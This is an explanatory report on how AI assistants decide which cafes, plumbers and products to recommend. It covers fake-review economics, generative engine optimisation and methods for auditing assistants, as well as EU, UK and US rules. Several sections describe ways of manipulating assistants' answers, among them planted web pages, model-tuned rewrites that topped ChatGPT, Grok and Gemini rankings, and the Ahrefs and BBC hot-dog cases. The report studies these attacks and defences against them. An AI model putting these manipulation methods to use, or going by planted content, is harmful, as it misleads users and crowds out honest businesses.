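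I know of no evidence that any company has done this, and companies have good reasons not to. Users who get worse answers can switch to another assistant, and OpenAI also earns money from subscribers who expect good answers. But these incentives are weaker when users can't easily tell that an answer is worse, and someone who gets three decent cafes has no reason to suspect that a fourth was left out.

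### Do more assistants mean less power for each?

ChatGPT has given small businesses a second large route to customers, which should weaken Google. A cafe that ranks poorly in Google's local pack may do well in ChatGPT, and it can claim profiles with both for free. The American court cited competition from AI companies as one reason for milder remedies against Google.

The assistants' answers also differ, so a venue missing from one company's assistant may still find customers through another's. But in Bali, most venues were missing from all four. Having more assistants helps well-documented businesses but does little for those with hardly any web presence.

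Google's hold on local data may be the last to weaken. If the ratings in ChatGPT's answers do come from Google, then Google would still strongly influence which restaurants people hear about, even if many of them moved to ChatGPT. OpenAI's profiles might eventually make ChatGPT less dependent on Google for opening hours and prices, because owners can supply those themselves, but reviews have to come from customers.

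Competition for users does not necessarily make it cheaper for a business to reach them, either. Economists describe a "competitive bottleneck", in which each customer uses only one platform while sellers need to be on all of them. If a regular ChatGPT user never looks anywhere else, a cafe can reach that person only through ChatGPT. The platforms then compete hard for users by offering free services and better answers, and recover the cost from sellers.

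In BrightLocal's July survey, three-quarters of people used several channels in a single search, so customers may still find a cafe on Google Maps or social media if an assistant's answer omits it. They won't find it if they let the assistant make the booking without checking elsewhere.

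## Do shorter answers reward manipulation?

According to OpenAI, no business can pay for a place in ChatGPT's answers. A business can still try to get one through deception, such as fake reviews or misleading web pages. Economists studied fake reviews long before AI assistants existed, and their work shows which businesses use them and what they gain.

### Who fakes reviews

Well-written fake reviews look real, so researchers need an indirect way to find them. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) treated restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter marked as suspicious as a proxy for fakes. The filter caught roughly 16% of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. Restaurants were more likely to commit review fraud when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to do so. Restaurants that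 faced more competition were more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews, presumably from rivals.

Yelp's filter surely misses some fakes and removes some honest reviews, so these patterns could partly reflect how the filter works. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could post, so faking a review meant paying for a room. This comparison avoided the need to identify individual fakes.

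The researchers tested whether the gap between TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews differed by type of hotel, because TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher overall, with an average of 3.5 stars against 3.95 on Expedia. They estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. That is a substantial number, since the average hotel had 37 five-star reviews there. They also estimate that a hotel next door to an independent with a small owner had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These estimates assume that TripAdvisor's users don't like independent hotels with small owners more than Expedia's users do.

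Small owners have more reason to post fake reviews because they have less to lose if caught. A fake review helps only one hotel, but a company that owns 41 hotels risks its reputation at all of them. When TripAdvisor learned that an executive at an Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, it put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

### What a bought review costs

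*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants joined the groups and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers did this. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then received a refund from the seller. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands.

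The seller's main cost in getting a fake review is the product. Suppose it sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. Including sales tax, payment fees and Amazon's 8% commission, one fake review costs the seller about $19. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers that cost after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price, which are often lower in quality.

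After sellers started buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. Average ratings rose by about 0.1 stars, but this gain faded within two to four weeks. To isolate the effect on sales, He and colleagues used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products started buying reviews around that time and got no boost. Those products' sales rank on Amazon worsened by about 22%, while the other products' rank improved by about 16%. The final version of *The Market for Fake Reviews*, published in 2022, also reports a large causal effect on sales.

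After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' sales fell and one-star reviews became more common. For products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the buying began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after the buying ended. Fake reviews could in principle help a good new product get started, but these results suggest that this wasn't their main use, because buyers of good products should have stayed satisfied.

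### Three names or ten

The same kind of calculation applies to a place in an AI answer:

gain = change in the chance of being named × customers per named place × profit per customer − cost − expected penalty

Suppose 50 similar cafes compete for 1,000 customers who follow an assistant's advice, and each customer brings $5 of profit. Cheating costs a cafe $100, including the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. If the assistant names ten cafes, each of them gets 100 customers, and an average cafe has a 20% chance of being named. If it names three, each of them gets about 333 customers, but the chance of being named falls to 6%.

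| Answer | Chance of being named | Extra customers | Extra profit | Gain after $100 of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten names | Rises from 20% to 30% | 10 | $50 | −$50 |
| Three names, same rise in points | Rises from 6% to 16% | 33 | $167 | $67 |
| Three names, same rise in proportion | Rises from 6% to 9% | 10 | $50 | −$50 |

Shorter answers make cheating more profitable only if cheating raises a business's chance of being named by a larger proportion than it would in a longer answer. Each place in a shorter answer is worth more but is harder to get. If cheating raises a cafe's chance by half in both short and long answers, these two effects cancel exactly.

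Shorter answers are most likely to reward manipulation by a business that narrowly misses the list. Moving from fourth place to third on a ranked page brings a cafe a few more customers, but in an answer with three names, the same move takes it from no customers to 333. Manipulation is also likely to be rewarded when a question is so specific that few web pages address it, because one tailored page could then be enough to get a business named.

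The profit on each customer probably matters more than the length of the answer. A roofer who earns $500 on a job would make $5,000 from the ten extra customers in the first row. A cafe would lose money even in the second row if the assistant sent 100 customers instead of 1,000. Cheating will therefore probably be more common among roofers, lawyers and dentists than among cafes.

### Why the return may be lower

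Assistants often name different businesses when someone repeats a question, so appearing in an answer is partly luck, which a cheat can't control. Answers also differ between assistants, and a trick that works on ChatGPT may do nothing in Gemini. A business might have to pay for several tricks to reach the same customers.

Owners also struggle to tell whether a trick has worked. If it raises a cafe's chance of being named from 20% to 30%, the owner would need to ask the assistant the same question nearly 300 times both before and after the trick to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Visitor statistics don't help much either, because most people who follow a recommendation reach the business's website without clicking the assistant's link.

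*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a website that adapted some of its pages for AI search. Its visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. A statistical adjustment put the effect of the changes at 1.8-fold. However, applying the same method to a period without changes suggests that chance could explain even this increase.

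This uncertainty discourages careful owners and helps companies sell services that don't work. Pitenin points out that the industry's standard product, a single check of a single assistant, mostly measures noise. A client who happens to appear in the second check but not the first may conclude that the money was well spent.

### From better stars to more mentions

Venues in Bali with more documentation, such as reviews and web mentions, appeared in answers more often, but venues with higher star ratings did not. If these associations are causal, the most useful way to cheat may shift from inflating ratings to faking reviews and mentions. This is an inference from the audits, and no audit has yet measured such a shift.

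A business trying to cheat its way into an AI answer would have more reason to buy a large number of reviews and less reason to make sure they are five-star. Four-star reviews would be enough, and might look less suspicious. Invented mentions on blogs and forums could also help, as could large numbers of thin web pages, each aimed at a slightly different question. Fake negative reviews of a competitor could backfire, because they add to its review count.

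Businesses would still have some reason to fake star ratings, because ratings seem to help a business once an assistant has found it, and many customers check them before they buy. So the new methods would probably add to the old ones rather than replace them.

Pitenin considered whether publishing these results could help people manipulate assistants, and concluded that platforms already encourage businesses to add the same features honestly. That is true of a website or a price list, but dishonest owners can also learn from the results which features to fake.

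### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is work on web content and listings intended to get a business mentioned or cited in AI answers. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*, which reported that such work could raise a source's visibility by up to 40%. Marketers often quote this figure as if it applied to a business's chance of appearing in ChatGPT.

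For each of 10,000 questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results and asked it to write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, and compared the new answers with the originals. They measured visibility as each page's share of the words in the answer, with less weight on later sentences.

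| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| More of the question's keywords | 17.7% |
| Citations of sources | 24.6% |
| Statistics | 25.2% |
| Quotations | 27.2% |

The 40% figure comes from adding quotations, which raised the rewritten page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%. Since the five pages' shares always add up to 100%, any gain for one page reduces the total left for the others. Citing more sources raised the rewritten page's share by 115% if it had been fifth in Google's results but lowered it by 30% if it had been first.

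Martinez's main criticism is that the model already had the page in front of it. A page first has to get that far:

chance of a citation = chance that the assistant searches × chance that the search finds the page × chance that the answer then cites it

Suppose the assistant always searches, finds a cafe's page 5% of the time and cites it in 20% of those cases. The page then appears in 1% of answers. If rewriting the page raises its citation rate by 40%, to 28%, it appears in 1.4% of answers. But if the rewrite also means that the search finds the page only 3.5% of the time, the total falls to just under 1%.

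Martinez describes a test called SAGEO Arena, which included the search step and covered about 171,000 documents. Rewriting the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to appear in the first 20 search results, and answers cited them 6% less often. Most research in the field still fixes the set of retrieved pages in advance, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). In another test, C-SEO Bench, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods.

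None of the studies Martinez reviewed showed a lasting improvement in how often several different assistants find a page. The best-supported advice is that a page should answer the question people ask and, for some questions, include clear prices and recent dates. Changes to formatting alone make little difference.

### Where honest work ends

Generative engine optimization (GEO) can be honest or deceptive. A cafe that corrects its opening hours, lists its prices and mentions its quiet back room gives both the assistant and customers better information. But a cafe can also invent a newspaper award, and the assistant may not be able to tell that the award is fake.

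Martinez proposes four tests of honest optimisation. The facts must remain true. Any statistics, reviews or references must be genuine. The page must inform readers and contain no hidden commands to the model. Finally, it must disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. A "ten best plumbers" page that a plumber secretly runs would fail the last test even if every sentence on it were true.

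Common GEO methods can produce misleading text without anyone intending it. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues used language models to rewrite descriptions of 80 invented products with five published methods. An automatic check flagged 86 of the 400 new descriptions, including all 80 from the method that adds statistics, for numbers that the product's specifications contradicted or did not support. A shop owner who asks an AI tool to make a page "more quantitative" could publish false claims without noticing.

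### Planted pages that changed answers

Kong and colleagues also tested whether the rewritten text changed what assistants recommend. They published the original and five rewritten versions of each product on a public website. All six had the same specifications and almost the same price, so each should have come first about one time in six if the wording made no difference.

The most effective method repeatedly adjusts text according to how a model ranks it. Text produced this way came first for 76% of products in ChatGPT, 68% in Grok and 66% in Gemini. The researchers had tuned the method partly on ChatGPT's rankings, which may have raised the ChatGPT figure. Link order also mattered in ChatGPT, where, with equal prices, the text came first for 74% of products when its link was last in the list and 94% when its link was first.

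By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of opening web pages, ranked this method's version last on average. It chose the original most often, for 45% of products, so text that improves a product's ranking with one model can worsen it with another.

A real shop would probably gain less than the pages in the experiment did. The assistants received the page addresses, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found the pages on their own. The rewriting also changed the customer reviews on each page, which an honest seller could not do, and the invented products had no established competitors.

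Two cases from journalism and marketing did include the search step. In December 2025, the marketing software company Ahrefs reported inventing a paperweight brand and spreading made-up stories about it online. Most of the AI tools it tested repeated some of the stories. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an invented ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, with himself at the top. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated it, but Claude did not.

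Hardly any genuine pages existed on either subject, so the planted ones had little competition. A fake "best pizza in New York" page would have to compete with thousands of real articles. But many local questions are more like the hot dog ranking. If someone asks for a piano tuner in a small town, an assistant may find only two or three relevant pages, and a single false one could determine the answer.

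Manipulation can also work in answers about ordinary products. Martinez cites a 2025 study in which text designed to influence the model raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34% to 59%. The AI companies have since changed their systems, so the same text may no longer work.

### Filters and spam policies

Review sites have the most experience defending against manipulation. Expedia made fake reviews expensive by requiring a booking, and Yelp filters suspicious ones. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had bought fakes, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But the deleted reviews had stayed up for more than 100 days on average, long enough for the sellers to profit.

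If cheating moves from reviews to web pages, these filters will catch less of it, and search engines will have to catch it instead. Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have covered "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI write them. Google can demote such pages or remove them from its results, which should also make them less likely to reach its AI answers. A penalty from Google does not necessarily affect an assistant that uses a different search engine.

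Assistants can also compare sources and give less weight to a page whose claims appear nowhere else. Martinez describes a defence called GRADA, which uses the relationships between retrieved documents in this way and reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy. But a cafe that opened last month may also have claims that appear only on its own website. A strict filter would hide honest new businesses along with the fakes, and loosening it would favour whoever can publish the most text.

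### The US rule on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, acted against fake reviews before it had a specific rule. In February 2019, for example, it brought a case against a weight-loss supplement seller that had bought reviews on Amazon. Its rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024 and allows courts to impose fines of up to $53,088 per knowing violation, as of 2025.

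The rule bans writing, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. A business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and its managers may not review it without disclosing their connection. It also may not present a website it controls as an independent source of opinions on a category of businesses that includes itself. This last ban matters most for AI answers because it covers the "ten best plumbers" page that the plumber secretly controls. It does not cover thin pages that make no false claim to independence.

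Enforcement began slowly. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. A large maximum fine does little to deter sellers who are unlikely to pay it. If the chance is one in 10,000 for each fake review, the expected penalty is about $5, much less than the $19 the review cost in the Amazon example. Sellers abroad may worry even less. A study by He and colleagues found trademark records for about 70% of the products in its sample, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China.

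A local business is easier to hold accountable because its owner has a fixed address, perhaps a professional licence, and neighbours who might report the business. A dentist could lose far more from public exposure than from the fine.

### Who can afford optimisation

Owners can do the most basic honest work for free. Correcting opening hours, adding prices and claiming free profiles might take an afternoon, and these steps have the strongest evidence behind them. Larger companies can do much more. If a monitoring service cost $3,000 a year (an invented price), a chain with 300 outlets would pay $10 per outlet, while an independent business would pay the full amount. The chain would also have enough data across its outlets to learn whether the service works.

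Which work is useful also depends on how well known a company is. Jack and colleagues, whose employer sells this kind of advice, recommend that category leaders explain how they differ from rivals, since assistants already find them. They advise little-known specialists to get onto the lists and guides that assistants read, and regional companies to seek coverage in their own region. Leaders can do this by editing their own websites, but small companies have to persuade other people to write about them, which takes contacts or money for publicity.

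A model can recognise a product but still rarely mention it to shoppers. Martinez cites a study of 112 start-ups in which ChatGPT recognised 99% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3% of answers to general questions about what to buy.

Competition may also force businesses to spend money without any of them gaining. If three rival plumbers each pay $100 a month to improve their visibility and the improvements cancel out, the assistant names them only as often as before. Any plumber who stops paying while the others continue risks being named less often. A large chain can keep paying for longer than an independent business can.

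Fake reviews and planted pages can be cheap enough for a small business, and a single outlet has less to lose than a chain if it is caught. If honest optimisation becomes too expensive for small businesses while penalties remain unlikely, more of them may be tempted to cheat, which would hurt the honest independents competing for the same few places in an answer.

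## How can outsiders check which businesses are named?

Owners who pay for optimisation and regulators who suspect manipulation both need to know how often an assistant names particular businesses. No company publishes these figures for a whole market, so outsiders have to ask the assistant questions and count the businesses it names. Small choices in how they do this can change the result.

### List the market first

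The list of businesses has to come from a source other than the assistant's answers, as Malthouse and colleagues recommend. No list is complete, but an auditor can estimate how much is missing by comparing it with a second list. If half the cafes on the second list are also on the first, the first probably covers about half the market. Pitenin used this method to estimate that Bali has about 9,400 venues. The census had 4,776, a list of recent Foursquare entries had 3,516, and about 1,789 were on both, which gives 4,776 × 3,516 / 1,789.

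This method assumes that a business on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Well-known cafes tend to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. Failing to recognise the same business on both lists makes it too high. Pitenin checked 120 Foursquare entries that seemed to be missing from the census, found a third of them there under slightly different names, and corrected the overlap.

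How a business got onto the list can also distort the results. Pitenin added 70 venues after looking up names that assistants had mentioned, but these lookups didn't collect opening hours. The added venues therefore seemed to have no listed hours, and because assistants had already named them, listing hours appeared to cut a venue's odds of a recommendation by almost half (an odds ratio of 0.54). Pitenin noticed the error and disregarded the result.

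### Write realistic questions

Researchers usually write their own questions, which may not resemble what people type. One of the Bali questions has nearly 50 words and mentions the user's age, length of stay and need for wifi. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions from public logs of real chatbot conversations. The researchers found 2,528 requests for commercial advice and tested 117 questions about physical products, typically eight words long. But people in these logs were unusually interested in technology, and the researchers excluded questions that mentioned a place, so the set is of little use for studying local businesses such as cafes or plumbers.

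An audit also needs several wordings of each question. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly on business software and services. Repeating a question gave lists with an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61. A small wording change, such as asking for the "top" product instead of the "best", reduced the overlap to 0.29. Adding a requirement, such as the size of the company, reduced it to 0.14, but different lists can be appropriate in that case, since a small start-up may well need different software from a bank.

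The drop to 0.29 is less certain because the researchers measured repetition and rewording on different sets of questions. Pitenin used the same questions for both and still found that rewording lowered the overlap from 0.45 to 0.30 for Gemini and from 0.40 to 0.19 for Perplexity, but barely changed it for Claude.

### Vary the place and the user

Location matters even more than wording for local questions. In the test by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's answers to "near me" requests from different locations shared 4% of their names, compared with 23% for identical requests. Checking one city would reveal 9% of all the businesses ChatGPT recommended across 15 US cities, and checking ten would reveal 69%. These figures would be 7% and 67% if the cities had no businesses in common, so the recommendations for different cities barely overlap. A cafe owner therefore needs to check only one place, but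 a national study of cafes needs to check many.

The auditor must also set the location in a way the assistant uses. Gemini takes the country from the network connection, so an auditor in Toronto who set the location to Boise would get answers for Canada. Pitenin avoided this by naming the place in every question.

Answers can also depend on who is asking. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* found that models suggested more expensive restaurants to richer users. To test whether this only reflected what people could afford, the researchers repeated the requests with the same generous budget for everyone. Eight of 13 differences between groups remained. The richest users still got restaurants that cost about $13 more per transaction than those suggested to the poorest, so the suggestions seem to reflect assumptions about taste as well as money.

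Auditors should also test with web search on if customers would have it on. When GPT-6 Luna had web search, the share of restaurants it never named rose in three of the five cities and did not fall significantly in any.

### Repeat every question

In Bali, repeating a question to the same assistant produced lists with an average overlap of 0.22 for Claude, 0.29 for ChatGPT, 0.40 for Perplexity and 0.45 for Gemini. Claude's figure may be low partly because Pitenin limited it to two searches per answer to save money. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested the consumer versions and found overlaps of 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because their method could count "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

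Most of this variation seems to be chance rather than change over time. When Pitenin repeated 16 questions two weeks later, the new answers resembled the old ones about as much as repeats within the original week had resembled each other. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) tested four AI search services in Switzerland with questions about three kinds of product. The overlap in brands was 0.33 to 0.48 for repeats within a day, no higher than the 0.45 to 0.59 found earlier between consecutive days.

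Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports a test by the marketing research company SparkToro in which the same list came back in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. The share of answers that named a brand was more consistent. It therefore makes sense to describe a business's visibility as a probability, such as appearing in 10% of answers, rather than as a rank, which is harder to measure.

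### Match the names to real businesses

A language model usually extracts the names from the answers, and it makes mistakes. Pitenin's extractor found 99.1% of the venues in a checked sample, and 97.6% of the names it extracted were correct. In one error, it recorded a variety of coffee as a cafe. Jack and colleagues had two models list the recommended brands in each answer, and counted a brand only if both models found it. The two models' lists had an overlap of only about 0.66. Some of the apparent variation between answers may therefore come from the extraction software.

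The auditor then has to match each name to a business. In Bali, 19.7% of mentions initially matched nothing in the census. More than a third of these were nicknames, old names or alternative spellings of venues that the census did include.

Matching errors can create a false advantage for one kind of business. Suppose 100 cafes are on Foursquare and 100 are not, and an assistant names 20 from each group. If the matching software fails to recognise seven of the 20 named cafes that are not on Foursquare, the audit records 20 named cafes in the first group and 13 in the second. The odds ratio is then (20/80) / (13/87), or about 1.7, even though being on Foursquare made no difference.

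Similarly, an early analysis in the Bali audit found that venues on Foursquare had 1.70 times the odds of being recommended. But the matching software had missed more of the venues that weren't on Foursquare. After Pitenin fixed the matching, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, which was not statistically significant. A company selling Foursquare listings could have advertised the first result without knowing it was wrong.

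The five-city restaurant audit classified every unmatched name as invented, an average of 31.1% across its models. But some may have been real restaurants that were missing from its 2024 data or that the matching software failed to recognise. Looking up each unmatched name individually, as Pitenin did, reduces this error.

### How many checks are enough?

If a cafe appears in 10% of answers, a single check has a 90% chance of missing it. The chance of missing it *n* times in a row is 0.9^*n*, which first falls below 10% at 22 checks. So the owner needs 22 checks to have at least a 90% chance of seeing the cafe named.

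If the cafe doesn't appear in any of the 22 checks, the owner still can't conclude that the assistant never names it. At the usual 95% confidence level, the assistant could be naming it in up to about 13% of answers. The owner would need 300 checks in a row without a mention to lower that limit to 1%.

Estimating a share takes more checks than spotting a cafe once. For a share *p* and a margin of error *m*, the number needed is

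*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* at 10% and *m* at 3 percentage points, this gives about 384. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many.

The formula assumes that every check is independent, but repeats of one wording are not independent checks of how the assistant treats a market. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in whether the cafe appears comes from the wording. With 384 checks, an auditor who asks 48 wordings eight times each gets a margin of about 4.7 points, while one who asks eight wordings 48 times each gets a margin of about 9.7 points. New wordings therefore usually reduce the margin more than extra repeats do.

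Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least seven times a day and combining the results over two to four weeks. The cafe would have only a 52% chance of appearing at all in seven runs. But asking their eight questions per product category seven times a day for two weeks produces 784 answers, enough for a reasonable estimate.

Confidence intervals can show that an apparent lead is uncertain. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) measured ChatGPT's citations on running gear in a sample of 200 questions. The website Tom's Guide received 9.5% of them (interval 5.5 to 12.5%) and Runner's World received 6.0% (4.0 to 8.0%). Because the intervals overlap, the sample doesn't establish which site ChatGPT cites more. In the study, gaps of less than five to seven percentage points often had overlapping intervals.

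### What each method can show

| Method | Sees real customers' questions | Sees competitors | Sees what customers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions, developer interface | No | Yes | No |
| Scripted questions, consumer product | No | Yes | No |
| Donated browsing data | Yes, from volunteers | In volunteers' answers | Clicks and searches, but few sales |
| Browser-extension experiment | Yes, from participants | In participants' answers | Clicks, and what caused them |
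| Platform's dashboard | Counts them without listing them | No | Clicks at most |

Developer interfaces are the cheapest option for large audits, and they let the auditor choose the model. They can also reveal part of the process, such as how many pages a search returns. In the product study, ChatGPT's search returned an average of 37 pages per answer, and the answers cited about three.

Customers, however, use the consumer versions of assistants, which can behave differently from the developer interfaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the consumer version of an assistant and then, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to its developer interface. Only 12.0% of the cited websites were shared between the two versions of ChatGPT, and 14.8% between those of Gemini. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference, because when the researchers repeated questions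 within the consumer versions, the overlap was 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. The comparison covers cited websites rather than recommended products, and the researchers could not confirm that both versions of ChatGPT used the same model. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the Bali and location studies, which both used developer interfaces. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health advice, adds that some settings of consumer chatbots are undocumented, so researchers cannot fully reproduce them.

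Scripts can also operate the consumer product itself. To make Google less likely to block their script as a bot, Xu and colleagues had it open a fresh browser for each search and type the query one character at a time with random pauses. This shows what a new user sees, but a regular user may see something else. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research finding that identical prompts can produce different answers once a chatbot has adapted to a user.

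Donated browsing data, like the panel that Iannelli and Ai used, include those personalised answers and the questions people really asked. But a panel of 10,000 Americans would have only one or two members in a town of 50,000, far too few to measure a cafe's visibility there. Browser-extension experiments, such as the one that hid AI Overviews, also have too few participants in small towns, but they can show what an answer causes people to do. An extension could change which cafes an answer names, although that would divert customers from real businesses without their owners' consent.

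The platforms' own dashboards draw on real use. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a report on how often AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features show links to a website. Owners can see the figures by page, country, device and date, but not by city. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*, Google's report doesn't include clicks or queries, and it isn't available for sites with too few appearances.

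Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* explains that the count covers links to the owner's site. If an overview recommends a cafe but links to a local guide, the link counts toward the guide's figures. A cafe without a website gets no figures. OpenAI's dashboard counts mentions of the business itself, which is more useful, but an owner cannot see how often ChatGPT names competitors.

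Only the platform has all the real questions and answers and could link them to bookings and purchases made through its own service. It would also need a cafe's sales records to measure how often people read the cafe's name, walk in and pay cash.

### Commercial trackers

Many companies sell tools that track how often assistants name a brand. According to Jack and colleagues, products such as Profound, Otterly and Semrush send a small, fixed set of questions at regular intervals and count mentions. Chen and Koudas add that such tools typically monitor from a single location.

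A tracker that works this way cannot calculate an invisibility rate, because it has no list of all the businesses in the market. If it sends "near me" questions from only one city, it reveals almost nothing about a chain's outlets elsewhere. Results from a developer interface may also differ from what customers see.

Small samples are another problem. With 30 checks a month, a cafe named in 10% of answers would appear three times on average. By chance alone, it would appear once or not at all in nearly one month in five, and six or more times in about one month in 14. The owner's chart could therefore show visibility doubling or falling almost to zero when the underlying rate was still 10%.

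Jack and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that tracking mentions question by question is unreliable in principle because so much depends on the wording. A tracker that always uses the same wording can detect a change for that wording if it repeats the question often enough, but it can't show whether the change also applies to customers who phrase the question differently.

Much of this criticism comes from people with something to sell, including Jack and colleagues. Sielinski works for IQRush, a company in the field, and Schulte has a university post but is also affiliated with a company called Aurora Intelligence. Academic teams have found the same instability, though, so the basic finding does not depend on the vendors' evidence.

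Search Engine Land, which Semrush owns, passes on SparkToro co-founder Rand Fishkin's advice to ignore rankings and count how often a business appears across many questions, each run many times. A tracker that does this in the right city and publishes its margin of error could be worth paying for. The owner of a small cafe could learn almost as much by asking an assistant five or six ordinary questions four times each, and would also notice if it gave the wrong opening hours.

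### A minimum report

Audits are hard to compare if each reports different figures. The table lists a proposed minimum set to report, with invented results for a town of 200 cafes and 2,000 answers.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Denominator | 200 cafes on the list, with an estimated 10 missing |
| Invisibility rate | 60% never recommended, or 45% of those with at least 50 reviews |
| Concentration | The top ten receive 48% of recommendations; Gini coefficient 0.80, including cafes never named |
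| Share of independents | 70% of cafes and 80% of recommendations |
| Accuracy | 1% of names closed, 5% unmatched; opening hours correct in 85% of a sample |
| Stability | Overlap of 0.35 for repeated questions and 0.25 for reworded ones |

Independents' share of recommendations means little unless it is compared with their share of all cafes. If they receive 80% of recommendations, they are overrepresented if they make up 70% of cafes and underrepresented if they make up 90%. Where data on visits exist, the report should also compare their share of recommendations with their share of visits.

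Results should be reported separately for each assistant, or weighted by how many people use it. In Pitenin's Bali sample, 43% of the answers came from Perplexity and only 22% from ChatGPT, because the budget allowed more repeats for Perplexity. A simple total therefore probably overstates how often real customers see the businesses that Perplexity names most.

The report should also include margins of error, the full list of questions, the dates, the location, the model versions and the source of funding. The number of answers is especially important for interpreting the invisibility rate, which tends to fall as an audit collects more answers. A cafe with a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in each answer has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 answers, but less than a 1% chance of never appearing in 5,000. A second audit that asks five times as many questions may therefore find fewer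 invisible cafes even if the assistant hasn't changed.

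## Which rules apply, and what would a workable transparency regime contain?

An audit can show that an assistant never names a particular florist, but only a legal duty can make the company behind the assistant explain why or correct a mistake. The European Union and Britain have several such duties, designed mainly for search engines and marketplaces. US federal rules deal with paid or fake content and don't require companies to explain their honest choices. The table shows the main rules in early December 2026.

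| Rule | Who has to comply | Does it reach AI answers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Search engines, marketplaces and booking sites of any size | Google's AI features and probably ChatGPT, when they search the web | In force, but the EU is negotiating its repeal |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Google Search and ChatGPT | In force for Google; starts for ChatGPT around the end of December |
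| UK fair ranking requirement | Google | AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not Gemini or ChatGPT | Google must comply by 17 December |
| UK publisher requirement | Google | AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, but not ChatGPT | In force since 3 December, with one part due in March 2027 |
| US rules on paid endorsements and adverts | Anyone who pays or receives payment for promotion | All assistants, for paid content only | In force |

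### The EU's duty to explain a ranking

The platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that depend on online services to reach customers. Article 5 requires a search engine to publish, in plain language, the main factors behind its ranking and their relative importance. If a business can pay to rank higher, the search engine must explain how that works. It does not have to reveal its algorithms, or details that would help people deceive consumers by manipulating the results.

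The regulation defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format". A few sentences naming four florists could count as such results. The newer Digital Services Act uses nearly the same definition, and the European Commission applied it to ChatGPT in August 2026. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that ChatGPT falls outside the older regulation when it searches the web. The case for applying the regulation is weaker when ChatGPT answers from its training alone, because it then has no search results to rank.

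This duty may not last, because the Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands agree that the parts that duplicate newer laws should go. But they argue that repealing the whole regulation, with only limited and temporary exceptions, would leave gaps in businesses' legal protection.

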